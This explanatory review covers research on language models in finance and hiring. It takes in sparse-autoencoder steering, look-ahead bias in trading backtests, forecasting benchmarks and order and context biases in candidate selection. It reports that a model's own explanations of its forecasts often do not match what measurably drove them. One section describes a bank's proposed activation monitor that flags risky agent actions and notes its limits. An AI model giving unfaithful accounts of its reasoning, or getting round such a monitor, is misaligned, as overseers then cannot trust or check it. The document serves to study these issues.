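To compare the measured contributions with the model's own account, Chen and colleagues gave it each article again with a numbered list of the 46 topics. They asked it to pick only the relevant topics, give them weights adding up to 100, and make its forecast. They then averaged each topic's weight and the size of its measured contribution over the sample. For each of the fourteen quantities, they calculated the correlation between the two averages across the 46 topics, a measure much like Matton and colleagues' faithfulness score.

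The correlation was statistically significant for ten of the fourteen quantities. The exceptions were the three-month Treasury bill rate, the corporate bond rate, residential investment, and state and local government spending. With 46 topics, a correlation of about 0.25 is significant at the 10% level, the loosest the study uses, so even a significant correlation could be fairly weak. For the four exceptions, the model's stated weights account for at most about 6% of the variation in the contributions.

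In the abstract, the researchers call this "a stark disconnect", which overstates the result. In the body of the paper, they write that the two accounts partly agree and that even partial agreement is a remarkable capability. Poor self-reports did not always come with poor forecasts. For example, the model's forecasts of residential investment agreed with those of professional forecasters better than its forecasts of most other quantities did.

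The comparison may understate how accurate the self-reports are. The researchers averaged the contributions over each month's articles before taking absolute values, so opposite effects cancel. If inflation features push the forecast up by 0.2 for half of the articles and down by 0.2 for the rest, the monthly average is zero, even though inflation affected every forecast. The weights in the model's self-reports are always positive and can't cancel, so an accurate self-report would look wrong. The contributions and self-reports also come from different runs. The contributions explain a one-letter answer, while the self-reports come from a prompt in which the model listed its topics before making a forecast. Listing them first may have changed how it reached the forecast.

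However, a high correlation wouldn't show that any particular explanation was right. A model that gave every article the same plausible weights could match the averages well and still be wrong about most individual forecasts. The test also covers only economic topics, so if the model had reacted to an article's tone or a company's name, neither account would include it.

The study adds a different kind of evidence. Matton and colleagues found unfaithful explanations by changing the facts in a question. Chen and colleagues left the article unchanged and measured influence inside the model, and they also found the explanations unreliable. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their shared conclusion is more credible than either result alone. The size of the gap between the explanations and what influenced the model remains uncertain.

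### The Treasury-bill error

The model's worst forecasts were for the three-month Treasury bill rate, the interest the US government pays to borrow for three months. They tended to go in the opposite direction from professional forecasters' predictions, with a correlation of −0.40, compared with 0.47 for real GDP growth. The model and the professionals disagreed about the rate mostly during the 2008 financial crisis, when the model predicted a sharp rise and the professionals predicted a fall.

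To find out why, Chen and colleagues gave the model one invented news item, that the US economy was in crisis because of the housing bubble, and asked for a forecast with a short explanation. The model predicted that the rate would probably increase. Its explanation was that nervous investors would buy Treasury bills as a safe haven, "increasing demand and pushing up their rates".

The first half of this explanation, known as a flight to safety, is right, but the conclusion is backwards because higher demand lowers a bill's return. A bill that costs $990 and pays $1,000 in three months earns about 1%, or about 4% a year. If demand drives the price up to $995, the bill earns about 0.5%, or about 2% a year. The answer also left out the central bank, which normally cuts interest rates in a crisis. By December 2008, the Federal Reserve had cut its main rate almost to zero.

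The researchers then raised the feature most strongly associated with quantitative easing, a central bank's purchases of bonds to push interest rates down. Given the same question, the model now predicted a fall, with the explanation that central banks typically lower rates to stimulate a weak economy. When the researchers raised the feature by the same amount for every article in the sample, the false spike in 2008 disappeared and the forecasts closely followed the professionals'.

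The experiment shows that raising this feature changed the forecast, because nothing else was different. It also shows that the model could already connect a crisis with rate cuts, although it had failed to do so without the change. But it does not show that a weak feature caused the error, because raising the feature could have offset an error with another cause. Raising other features that lower the forecast might have removed the spike too, and trying this with a few of them, by the same amount, would show whether the effect was specific to this one.

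The evidence for the cause of the error is mostly the model's own explanation. This is a problem because the Treasury bill rate is one of the four quantities for which the study found no significant link between the model's stated topics and the measured contributions. The contributions for 2008 would be better evidence, but the paper's account of the error doesn't use them. They could show whether the features for central-bank policy were inactive in those months, or active but pushing the forecast the wrong way.

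The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight when they found this fix. They knew what had happened to interest rates in 2008, and knew enough economics to look for a feature about central banks. In their favor, they did not adjust the feature's strength from month to month, and the sample includes years in which rates rose. But the sample ends in 2021. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by more than four percentage points, and a model with this feature permanently turned up might have predicted falling rates all year. Applying the same feature at the same strength to articles from 2022 would be a fair test. The explanation of the cause is plausible, but for now it is a guess.

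### Told to be cautious, the model chose the worse project

People more often adjust a model by changing the prompt than by changing its internal features. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods by making the model more averse to risk when choosing between US Treasuries and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Raising a feature for caution changed the probability of choosing Treasuries gradually. Telling the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse changed it in jumps. The responses of GPT-5.5, a much larger model, also jumped, even when the instructions differed by only about one percentage point.

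When the prompt asked for 100% more risk aversion, the features for risk aversion rose most, but the largest side effect on another concept was about half as big. Steering through the feature caused much smaller side effects. The experiment's design partly explains this, because the researchers added one feature's direction at the same layer where they took the measurements, whereas a prompt changes the activations from the first layer on.

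They then offered the model two projects with exactly the same risk. Project Alpha had a net present value of $12 million and Project Beta had one of $7 million. Net present value is what a project's future cash is worth today, minus its costs, so Alpha is the better choice however cautious the investor is. When they turned up the feature, the model kept choosing Alpha at every strength. When they gave it increasingly strong instructions to be risk-averse, it eventually switched to Beta. Activity fell in the features for capital budgeting and the cost of capital, and rose in those for hedging.

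The model may have treated the smaller figure as the more cautious choice, since lower returns usually come with lower risk. Alternatively, the instruction may have pushed the model toward an option number rather than a project. In the paper's investment prompts, the safe option is always number 2, and Project Beta is also number 2. In a similar test on bond prices, the right answer was number 2, and the model got it wrong when told to be less risk-averse. Swapping the order of the options would show which explanation is right.

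Either way, putting "be conservative" in a prompt for lending or investment decisions can change answers that have nothing to do with risk. The user would see only the answer, not how the instruction affected it.

### Reducing optimism about company news

In the study's last steering experiment, the model classified 2.1 million Reuters news alerts about US-listed companies, published overnight between 2015 and 2024, as good or bad for the share price. It classified 67.6% of them as good, although the shares rose during the trading day in only 48.7% of cases. The researchers changed a feature for positive sentiment, or prompted the model to be more or less optimistic.

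| Setting | Alerts classified as good | Average daily return, good news | Average daily return, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% |
| Feature lowered by 100 | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% |
| Feature raised by 100 | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% |
| Prompt, strongest pessimism | 0.0% | 0.66% | 0.33% |
| Prompt, strongest optimism | 92.6% | 0.54% | −2.21% |

They also simulated a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against shares with bad news. They judged it by the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much returns vary. Lowering the feature raised the ratio from 4.24 to 4.51. With the most extreme prompts, the ratio fell to 0.28 and 1.67.

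The gain is real but modest. It probably came from steadier returns rather than from telling good news from bad more sharply, because the table shows that lowering the feature narrowed the gap between the two average returns from 1.89 to 1.72 percentage points. The researchers tried six strengths on the same data they used to measure performance, so the best result probably overstates the gain somewhat.

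The prompts were also a weak baseline, because a prompt that makes the model reject almost every alert leaves the portfolio with hardly anything to buy. A fairer comparison would use the model's probabilities and count news as good only above, say, 0.6 instead of 0.5. That would also reduce the optimism gradually, without requiring an autoencoder.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used the 7,278 features to predict share prices. Their portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for one based on the model's ordinary activations, but the share of correct predictions rose only from 50.90% to 51.45%. Zhang, Liu and Du (2025), in *SAE-FiRE*, also found a small gain when they used sparse autoencoders to predict whether company earnings would beat analysts' forecasts. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.3% for the smaller of their two models. Both studies took the features from a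 middle layer and the ordinary activations from the last one, so the choice of layer may explain part of the improvement. There is no sign that using labeled features made the predictions worse.

The model may also have seen later prices and events in its training data. This would inflate the returns, though it matters less when comparing the same model with and without steering.

### How far to trust the features

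Critics of sparse autoencoders doubt that the features correspond to concepts the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet by the usual measure, all four captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Google DeepMind trained one of the three weak types for Gemma 2.

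The same researchers also trained autoencoders on real activations from two small language models, with part of each autoencoder frozen at random values. These partly random versions scored about the same as fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained versions, and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts in the model, compared with 0.72.

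*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites further evidence of problems with sparse autoencoders. In one study, only about 30% of features reappeared when researchers trained the same autoencoder again from a different random start. In another, steering with features worked less well than prompting, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opposite. The two results may be compatible, because prompting can be better at producing a strong effect but worse at producing a small, controlled one.

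These criticisms weaken the labels more than the steering results. If raising a feature reverses a forecast, that effect is real whatever the feature is called. But the claim that the model neglected quantitative easing depends on the feature representing quantitative easing, rather than low interest rates or bad economic news in general. The topic contributions and the comparison with the model's self-reports depend on thousands of such labels, which came from phrases written by another language model. If many of them are wrong, some of the mismatch comes from bad labels rather than inaccurate self-reports.

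### Monitoring a bank's AI agents

Tatsat and Shater (2025), two researchers at Barclays, have proposed using these methods in banking. In *Beyond the Black Box*, they used features of small Gemma models to flag biased language in loan files. They looked for features that responded to biased statements, then scored each sentence by the share of its active features that these made up. The method flagged "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan", which scored 0.41, but not a sentence that mentioned only income and debt, which scored 0.25. The published table contains just five sentences, all invented. The method also checks only what a file contains, so it would miss a biased decision based on neutral text.

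They also strengthened a model's credit-risk feature while it sorted financial news into five grades, from very negative to very positive. The number of "very positive" items it graded correctly rose from 654 to 953. They write that such methods are hard to scale to large models and that finance has no agreed benchmark for checking whether an interpretation is right.

Their next paper, *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), is about AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as looking up data or placing a trade. Bank staff normally learn of a bad action from the logs, after it has happened. The paper proposes a monitor that reads the model's activations just before each action and translates them into features. One small classifier then estimates whether the agent needs to use a tool, and another estimates whether its next action carries low, medium or high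 risk. Software could then let the action go ahead, send it to a person for review, or block it. The researchers tested the classifiers on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

"Risk" here depends on the type of action. Looking something up is low-risk, while logging in or sending a message outside the bank is high-risk. The monitor could therefore stop an agent before it sends an email, but it isn't designed to detect bad reasoning behind a routine entry in a loan file.

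Tatsat and Shater found that a classifier using the raw activations predicted better than one using the features. They still prefer the features because a person investigating a warning can see which ones triggered it. That advantage depends on the accuracy of the features' labels, which Korznikov and colleagues question. Tatsat and Shater also switched off important features to see whether the warning changed. This tests only the monitor, and they leave open whether those features cause the agent to act.

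*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the monitor as a "research setup". The bank couldn't apply it to every model it uses. *Barclays pushes Claude deeper into banking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Barclays is extending Anthropic's Claude across software development, operations and customer support, and expects half its developers to be using Claude Code by the end of the year. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights or activations, so only Anthropic could run this kind of monitor on it.

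## Stock forecasts that may come from memory

Chen and colleagues tested their model on old news, and its training data may have included reports of what happened next. When a language model correctly forecasts a past event, it may have inferred the outcome from the news or recalled it from training, and the answer looks the same either way. Recalling the outcome would be a case of look-ahead bias, which is the use of information in a historical test that nobody had at the time. A model can't recall next month's prices, so a good result on past data may be a poor guide to how it would do in practice.

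In July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, ticker symbol and that date. Asked whether the price went up or down, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Given the loan headline instead, it rated the news as good for the share price because the loan "boosts prospects". The explanation is sensible, but it doesn't show whether information about the outcome in the model's training data also influenced the answer.

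### A forecast with part of the answer mixed in

Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast like this:

forecast = μ + γ × L × ε

Here μ is the best possible forecast from the news alone, and ε is the surprise, the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. The memorization strength L, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model absorbed about the outcome for that company and date. γ, also from 0 to 1, measures how strongly memorized outcomes affect the model's forecasts in general.

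Suppose a company's news justifies a forecast of +1%, but its shares fall by 3%. The surprise is −4 percentage points. If L is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the contamination is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−4) = −1.6 points, so the model forecasts −0.6%. This forecast gets the direction right and misses by 2.4 points instead of 4. A pessimistic analyst might have forecast −0.6% from the same news, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether it came from memory. If the date were after the end of the training data, L would be 0 and the model would forecast +1%.

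To estimate L, the researchers asked the Kodak question about every company and date in their data. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and its recall score is the probability of "up" plus that of "down". Because the question contains no news, they attribute any "up" or "down" answer to training. The score averaged 0.41 for headlines from 2012 to 2023, when Llama's training data end, and stayed below 0.0001 for those from 2024.

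A high score means the model gives a definite answer, which may still be wrong. In the higher-scoring half of the data, moving from a fully confident "down" to a fully confident "up" was associated with a next-day return only about 0.6 percentage points higher. Share prices moved by more than 1% on about half of the days in the sample, so accurate recall would probably have produced a gap several times larger.

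### Inside and outside the training period

If the model's forecasts draw on memorized outcomes, they should be more accurate where the recall score is high. Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the model rated Bloomberg headlines as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares. In the other, it read the start of an earnings call, where executives discuss results with investors, and predicted whether the company would raise or cut its capital spending. The researchers compared those predictions with the company's capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of assets.

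| Task and period | Average recall score | Effect of the forecast alone, in points | Extra effect at a recall score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 2012–2023 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.16 (t = 3.6) |
| Headlines, 2024 | Almost 0 | 0.44 | Not significant (t = 1.1) |
| Earnings calls, 2006–2020 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.51 (t = 2.0) |
| Earnings calls, 2023–2024 | Almost 0 | 0.23 | Not significant (t = 1.4) |

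The t-statistic compares an estimate with its margin of error, and values above about 2 are significant. A "good" headline predicted a next-day return 0.14 points higher than a neutral one when the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher when the score was 1.

The results after the cut-off, the date when the training data end, are less decisive than they look. Nearly all the recall scores were close to zero, and with so little variation the test was unlikely to produce a significant result. The recall answers also predicted capital spending after the cut-off (t = 3.0), even though the training data could not have included those outcomes. Tiny differences in the probabilities of those answers may reflect general knowledge about which companies invest heavily.

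The extra effect before the cut-off could also have another cause. Recall scores for headlines peaked in 2020, at an average of about 0.88, and news may have moved prices more in such a turbulent year. The researchers adjusted for each day's average return, but that doesn't account for a stronger reaction to news.

Even so, the headline results suggest some contamination. They also suggest that it isn't the main source of the model's skill, because the forecasts' effect was about twice as large in 2024 as in the training period.

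### Why confidence does not settle the matter

Gao and colleagues tested whether the model was more confident about outcomes it remembered than about ones it inferred. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen rating of each headline. Forecasts with higher confidence predicted returns better. But when they included both confidence and the recall score, each kept almost exactly the same effect as before, so the two measure different things.

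A model can be confident because a headline is clear or because it has memorized what followed. The model's average confidence was 0.986 both in the training period and in 2024, when recall was impossible, so this measure did not distinguish the two causes. Entropy, a common measure of model uncertainty, would have the same limitation.

### Keeping the future out of the test

The simplest remedy is to test only on dates after the cut-off. This removes memorized outcomes, provided the developer states the date correctly, but it leaves little data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that with about a year of daily returns, a trading program would have to beat the market by roughly 14 percentage points a year, after adjusting for its investing style, before anyone could rule out luck. Developers usually replace a model before it has built up a longer record.

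Researchers can also train models on older data only. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also developed the recall test, trained twelve small models whose data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. For each year's headlines, they compared the model trained only on earlier data with the 2024 model. The portfolio based on the models trained only on earlier data had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for the one based on the 2024 model.

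Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. This measures the value of the signal in which the two models differ, so it overstates how much the whole result was inflated. In the direct comparison, the predicted return rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points. But these models have only 1.3 billion parameters, and larger ones may memorize more. Retraining a leading model for every year of a test would cost far too much.

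Hiding company names and dates takes fewer resources, but it can remove information that a forecast needs. In Wang's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses about how individual shares moved in 2022 correlated at 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cut-off. Yet revealing the names did not improve the forecasts it made from the same data. In Gao and colleagues' terms, L was high but γ was apparently close to zero, so a model can have memorized a period without using that memory in a particular task.

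### Detecting or removing memorized outcomes

Membership tests estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model gives its words. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used such tests to build a filter that would let investors discard forecasts that may come from memory, but they found that the filter didn't work.

The researchers calculated scores for seven models on prompts about 50 large companies, then checked whether the scores could pick out the models whose training data covered a given date. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best raw scores reached 0.99. But some models give higher probabilities to almost any text, and those models also tended to have later training cut-offs. After the researchers adjusted for each model's usual scores, the result fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, which showed that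 the raw scores had distinguished between models rather than detected memorized prompts.

An earlier version of the study reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filtered portfolio. The researchers had charged trading costs to the portfolios they compared it with but not to their own, and had treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days. They withdrew the claim. With these errors corrected and more dates added, the portfolio using a repaired version of the filter had a ratio of 0.37, while simply leaving out the weakest model gave 0.38. Gao and colleagues' recall question avoids the problem of comparing scores between models, but it tests a whole set of forecasts and can't show that any single forecast didn't come from memory.

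Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to remove the memory while the model is answering. They train one small model on the information to forget and another on information to keep. At each step, they adjust the large model's probability for every possible token:

new probability ∝ P × (q / p)^α

P, q and p are the probabilities from the large model, the "keep" model and the "forget" model, and α sets the strength of the correction. The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the large model and the "forget" model both give "up" 0.8 and "down" 0.2, while the "keep" model gives each 0.5. With α at 1, "up" becomes 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5 and "down" becomes 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.5, which removes the memorized lean toward "up".

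Merchant and Levy tested this on 41 corporate takeovers that Gemma 3 27B had memorized. They asked the model to suggest likely targets as if it were the end of the year before each deal. With the correction, the model named the real target significantly less often. Its score on a general knowledge exam also fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the version.

The correction is promising, but removing a list of known deals is much easier than removing everything that happened after a certain date. The researchers also chose deals that the small model mostly didn't know beforehand, which made the correction more likely to work. They warn that it can become unstable if the small models format their answers differently from the large one. They did not test whether it makes a simulated trading record trustworthy.

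### What remains of the profits

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. In 51 of these, the test period may have overlapped with the training data, so the models could have remembered what happened, and 50 of the 51 had no control for this. About half of the 75 deducted no trading costs, and the median test lasted 12 months. The papers come from one curated collection, and language models classified them, though a script checked the supporting quotations.

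When researchers do apply stricter tests, the profits tend to shrink or disappear. Zhang reports that *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) reran earlier strategies across two decades and more than 100 shares and other assets, and that most of their advantage vanished.

Wang ran six models 91 times in three US market periods: a rise in 2026, a fall in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. No run had a significant return beyond what exposure to the market and to common investing styles explained. That return averaged −2.3% a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, so a single good run is weak evidence of a model's skill.

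Look-ahead bias can also come from the test itself. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. Matching headlines to prices by calendar date gave a profit of 32.0 basis points per trade. But many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so those trades used prices set before the news. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

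These losses and the high Sharpe ratios of the clean DatedGPT models can both be right, because the studies tested different kinds of trading. Yan and colleagues simulated daily trades on headlines and don't mention deducting costs, while Wang's agents paid costs and chose once a week among 56 of the largest US companies. Wang also found that GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines had a weak but significant link with the next day's returns. Trading on those ratings would have meant replacing 82% of the top-rated shares every day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have eliminated the gain.

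### Forecasts of events that have not happened yet

The cleanest test is to ask a model to forecast events that haven't happened yet. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with the betting market on all 104 matches of the tournament. The models forecast each match before it was played, so they could not have memorized the result.

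Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs such tests all year. In its tournaments, described in *FutureEval*, developers enter bots and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In spring 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals' lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, a bot placed 33rd in a field of 1,130 in spring, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By September, AI systems had taken the top two places, AFP reported in October 2026.

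These results make it hard to argue that language models only recall. But the bots can look up current news and other people's forecasts, so the results reflect the whole system rather than the model alone. Most of the questions also aren't about share prices, and a forecaster can do well on them without knowing more than the market.

That difference matters on ForecastBench, another live test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the questions for which forecasters received a market's current price. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and after correction for that many tests, none had done better than copying the price. A trader who only matches the price makes no profit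 and still pays trading costs.

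## How irrelevant context sways a model that is unsure

A model's decision can depend on unrelated text in the prompt, such as the verdict on the previous applicant or a note about someone's charity work, just as a forecast can depend on something the model memorized.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

An experiment in spring 2026 tested whether a model's verdict on one item depends on the verdicts before it. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items. They judged whether code was ready for production, whether an online comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each model first judged each item ten times in fresh conversations. It then judged the same item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts on other items. Those earlier verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

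The experiment collected 84,088 responses. The earlier verdicts changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons, and the effect was significant in ten of the twelve models. It was about half as large in GPT-5.2 as in the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

Models in the study seem to have said "yes" more often whether the earlier verdicts in the conversation were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The study's score is the change in how often a model gives the answer that prevailed earlier. It was +5.3 percentage points after mostly "yes" verdicts and −11.3 after mostly "no" verdicts. The researcher concluded that models drift toward the prevailing verdict, but the negative score seems to contradict this.

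On the code questions, direct measurements show that GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B became more likely to answer "yes" after both kinds of history. The researcher reads the negative score as a move toward "no", which can't be right for these questions. Both models started with a "yes" probability of about 0.13, which could not have fallen by the 36 points reported for one test. They may have been very strict about code until they had examples to compare it with.

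Evenly mixed verdicts shifted the answers almost as much as a run of "no" verdicts did. When the researcher replaced the verdicts with factual questions, such as one about the capital of France, the shift on code fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama. The shift may therefore depend more on whether the model has judged other items than on what it decided. Overall, five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty.

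### Why borderline decisions move most

A language model gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two answers, the difference between the scores equals the log-odds:

log-odds = log (p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of "yes" and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.98 has log-odds of about 3.9.

Suppose irrelevant text adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A probability of 0.50 becomes 0.62, but one of 0.98 becomes only 0.988. If the software always takes the more likely answer, the text changes the decision only for applicants whose probability started between 0.38 and 0.50.

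The conversation experiment allows a rough check because the researcher grouped the results by how much each model's ten baseline answers varied. The last column below shows what a constant push of 0.55 would do if the starting probabilities were 0.98, 0.85 and 0.50. The value 0.55 was chosen to fit the bottom row.

| Baseline answers | Observations | Average shift, in points | Shift from a constant push, in points |
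|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 6,203 | 4.1 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| One or two in ten differed | 444 | 9.2 | 5.8 to 8.4 |
| More evenly divided | 432 | 13.5 | 13.4 |

The order of the rows fits the simple account, but the size of the shift in the top row doesn't fit it well. That shift is much smaller than the one on divided items, yet several times what the account predicts. Starting probabilities of about 0.94 would explain it, but then nearly half of the items in that row should have produced at least one stray answer in ten, and 88% of all observations had none.

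The push must therefore be much stronger for some items than for others. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five comments in all ten trials, but accepted them in all ten after a run of mostly "no" verdicts. Moving a probability from 0.05 to 0.95 takes a push of 5.9 in log-odds. These five were the most extreme cases among the comments marked as ambiguous, but they show that context can change a model's answer even when it otherwise gives the same answer every time.

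### Cases that look hard to people

An employer might try to protect applicants by having a person review the cases that look difficult. The experiment suggests that this would miss many of the decisions on which a model's answers vary. The researcher marked some items as ambiguous in advance, but in 79% of the observations on those items, the model gave the same answer every time. Items marked as clear made up 44% of the observations where the baseline answers varied.

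The labels were somewhat informative, since answers varied for 21% of observations on items labeled ambiguous and 8% on items labeled clear. They were also partly a matter of opinion. When five outside annotators labeled the same items, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and only 0.28 for code.

Running the model several times, or reading its probabilities, is a better way to find the cases on which it is unsure.

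### Who comes first

The items in that experiment were unrelated to hiring, but Rozado (2026) tested the effect of order with CVs in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. The study gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, most models substantially favored the candidate presented first.

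In the same study, models that had to choose between a man and a woman chose the woman 56.9% of the time, although each CV appeared under both a man's and a woman's name. When the models rated CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was negligible. A small preference does little harm when similar candidates get nearly equal ratings, but it can decide the outcome when a model must choose one of them.

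In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three small models compare invented résumés in four quality tiers. When comparing two of the strongest candidates, the models tended to choose the first one listed, but with two of the weakest, they tended to choose the second. With three candidates, GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle one in three of the four tiers. The researchers don't know of any similar pattern in people.

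An order effect may only break ties, which is fairly harmless, or it may make a model pass over the candidate it otherwise favors. Suppose a model favors Ana over Ben by 0.2 in log-odds, and being listed first adds 0.5 for either candidate. The model then favors Ana by 0.7 when she is listed first and Ben by 0.3 when he is. Software that always takes the more likely answer will choose whoever is listed first, so the model looks indifferent between them.

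Yin and colleagues look for the hidden preference by randomly sampling the model's answers many times with the candidates in each order. In the example, Ana would win 67% of the time when she is first and 43% when she is second, or 55% overall. They also found such preferences between résumés, and in one pair the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other. But detecting a slight preference can take many runs. It would take more than 400 to distinguish Ana's 55% from a coin toss.

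Shuffling the order once takes much less computation and stops the same people from always coming first, but Ben would still beat Ana half the time.

Order can also matter within a single application. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), models rated candidates described by the same adjectives in different orders. When the ratings differed, the models gave higher ratings to the version with negative traits first and positive ones last.

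The other people on a shortlist can also change the result. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that an alternative that should have made no difference could change which candidate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose. The order of the candidates also mattered. In one order, the probability of choosing the target candidate for a nursing job rose from near zero to almost one.

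Most of these models are old, and it isn't clear that newer ones do better. Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that the order of evidence affected newer models more than it affected their predecessors. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of five current models, being listed first gave an advantage of only about a tenth of a rank.

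### Choosing among 160 options

Real vacancies attract many more than two or three candidates. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open models between 5 and 160 options, only one of which was correct. The tasks included answering general questions and choosing medical diagnoses, but not hiring. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and kept falling at up to 640 options. A strong commercial model also got worse.

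The researchers measured the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the strongest wrong one. These scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the gap is the log-odds of the correct answer against the wrong one. As the list grew, the gap shrank and sometimes became negative, mostly because the correct answer's score fell while the strongest wrong answer's score stayed about the same.

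At the same time, the models increasingly chose options near the start of the list. They were less likely to choose the correct answer the later it appeared, and more likely to stick with a wrong answer they had favored if it appeared early. Reversing the numbers on the options didn't remove the pattern, so a preference for low numbers doesn't fully explain it. The two findings fit together because an advantage of 0.5 for early options can overturn a gap of 0.3 but not a gap of 3.

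The length of the prompt explains only part of the decline. Adding about 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text hardly lowered accuracy on the general questions, though it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the diagnoses by 8.5 points. Having the models write out their reasoning raised accuracy but didn't stop the decline.

Two changes to the procedure worked better, though both require more computing. Each raised accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options. In one, the model picked the best option in each small group and then compared the winners. In the other, it judged the whole list in several random orders, and the researchers combined the results.

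An employer would have to adapt the first method, because hiring rarely has exactly one correct answer. Two excellent applicants could end up in the same group, and if only one person advanced from each group, one of them would be eliminated by chance. Advancing several people from each group would be safer.

### A note that has nothing to do with the job

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested how irrelevant text affects recruitment decisions. They asked a model to choose the best of five candidates. The best candidate met all three criteria (education, experience and skills), while the others met two each. They then added an irrelevant note to one of the weaker candidates.

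| Model | Chose the best candidate, without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 51.0% |

The result for Gemini 3 Pro is the least reliable because its accuracy without any added text varied from 56.5% to 91% across the study's recruitment tests, much more than the note changed it.

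In a follow-up with GPT-4o, the researchers varied how much better the best candidate was. When the other candidates missed one criterion, the note lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 71.5%, and the model chose the candidate with the note 28% of the time, up from 13%. When the others missed two criteria, accuracy was 98.5% with and without the note.

This is roughly what the log-odds account predicts. In the harder version, the note reduced the best candidate's lead over the candidate with the note by about 0.9. The same reduction in the easier version would lower accuracy by only about 1.5 points, which a 200-case test could easily miss.

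Most of the lost choices went to the candidate with the note, so "distraction" may not be quite the right word. In the study's parallel test on academic papers, the notes mentioned things like volunteering at an animal shelter or donating money to save polar bears. If the recruitment notes were similar, the models may have counted them as merits. An employer would still not want such notes to outweigh a missing qualification.

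The weaker candidate's position changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points in these recruitment tests, much less than the note did. Other studies found strong order effects, but in these tests one candidate was clearly better on the stated criteria. The models and the number of candidates also differed.
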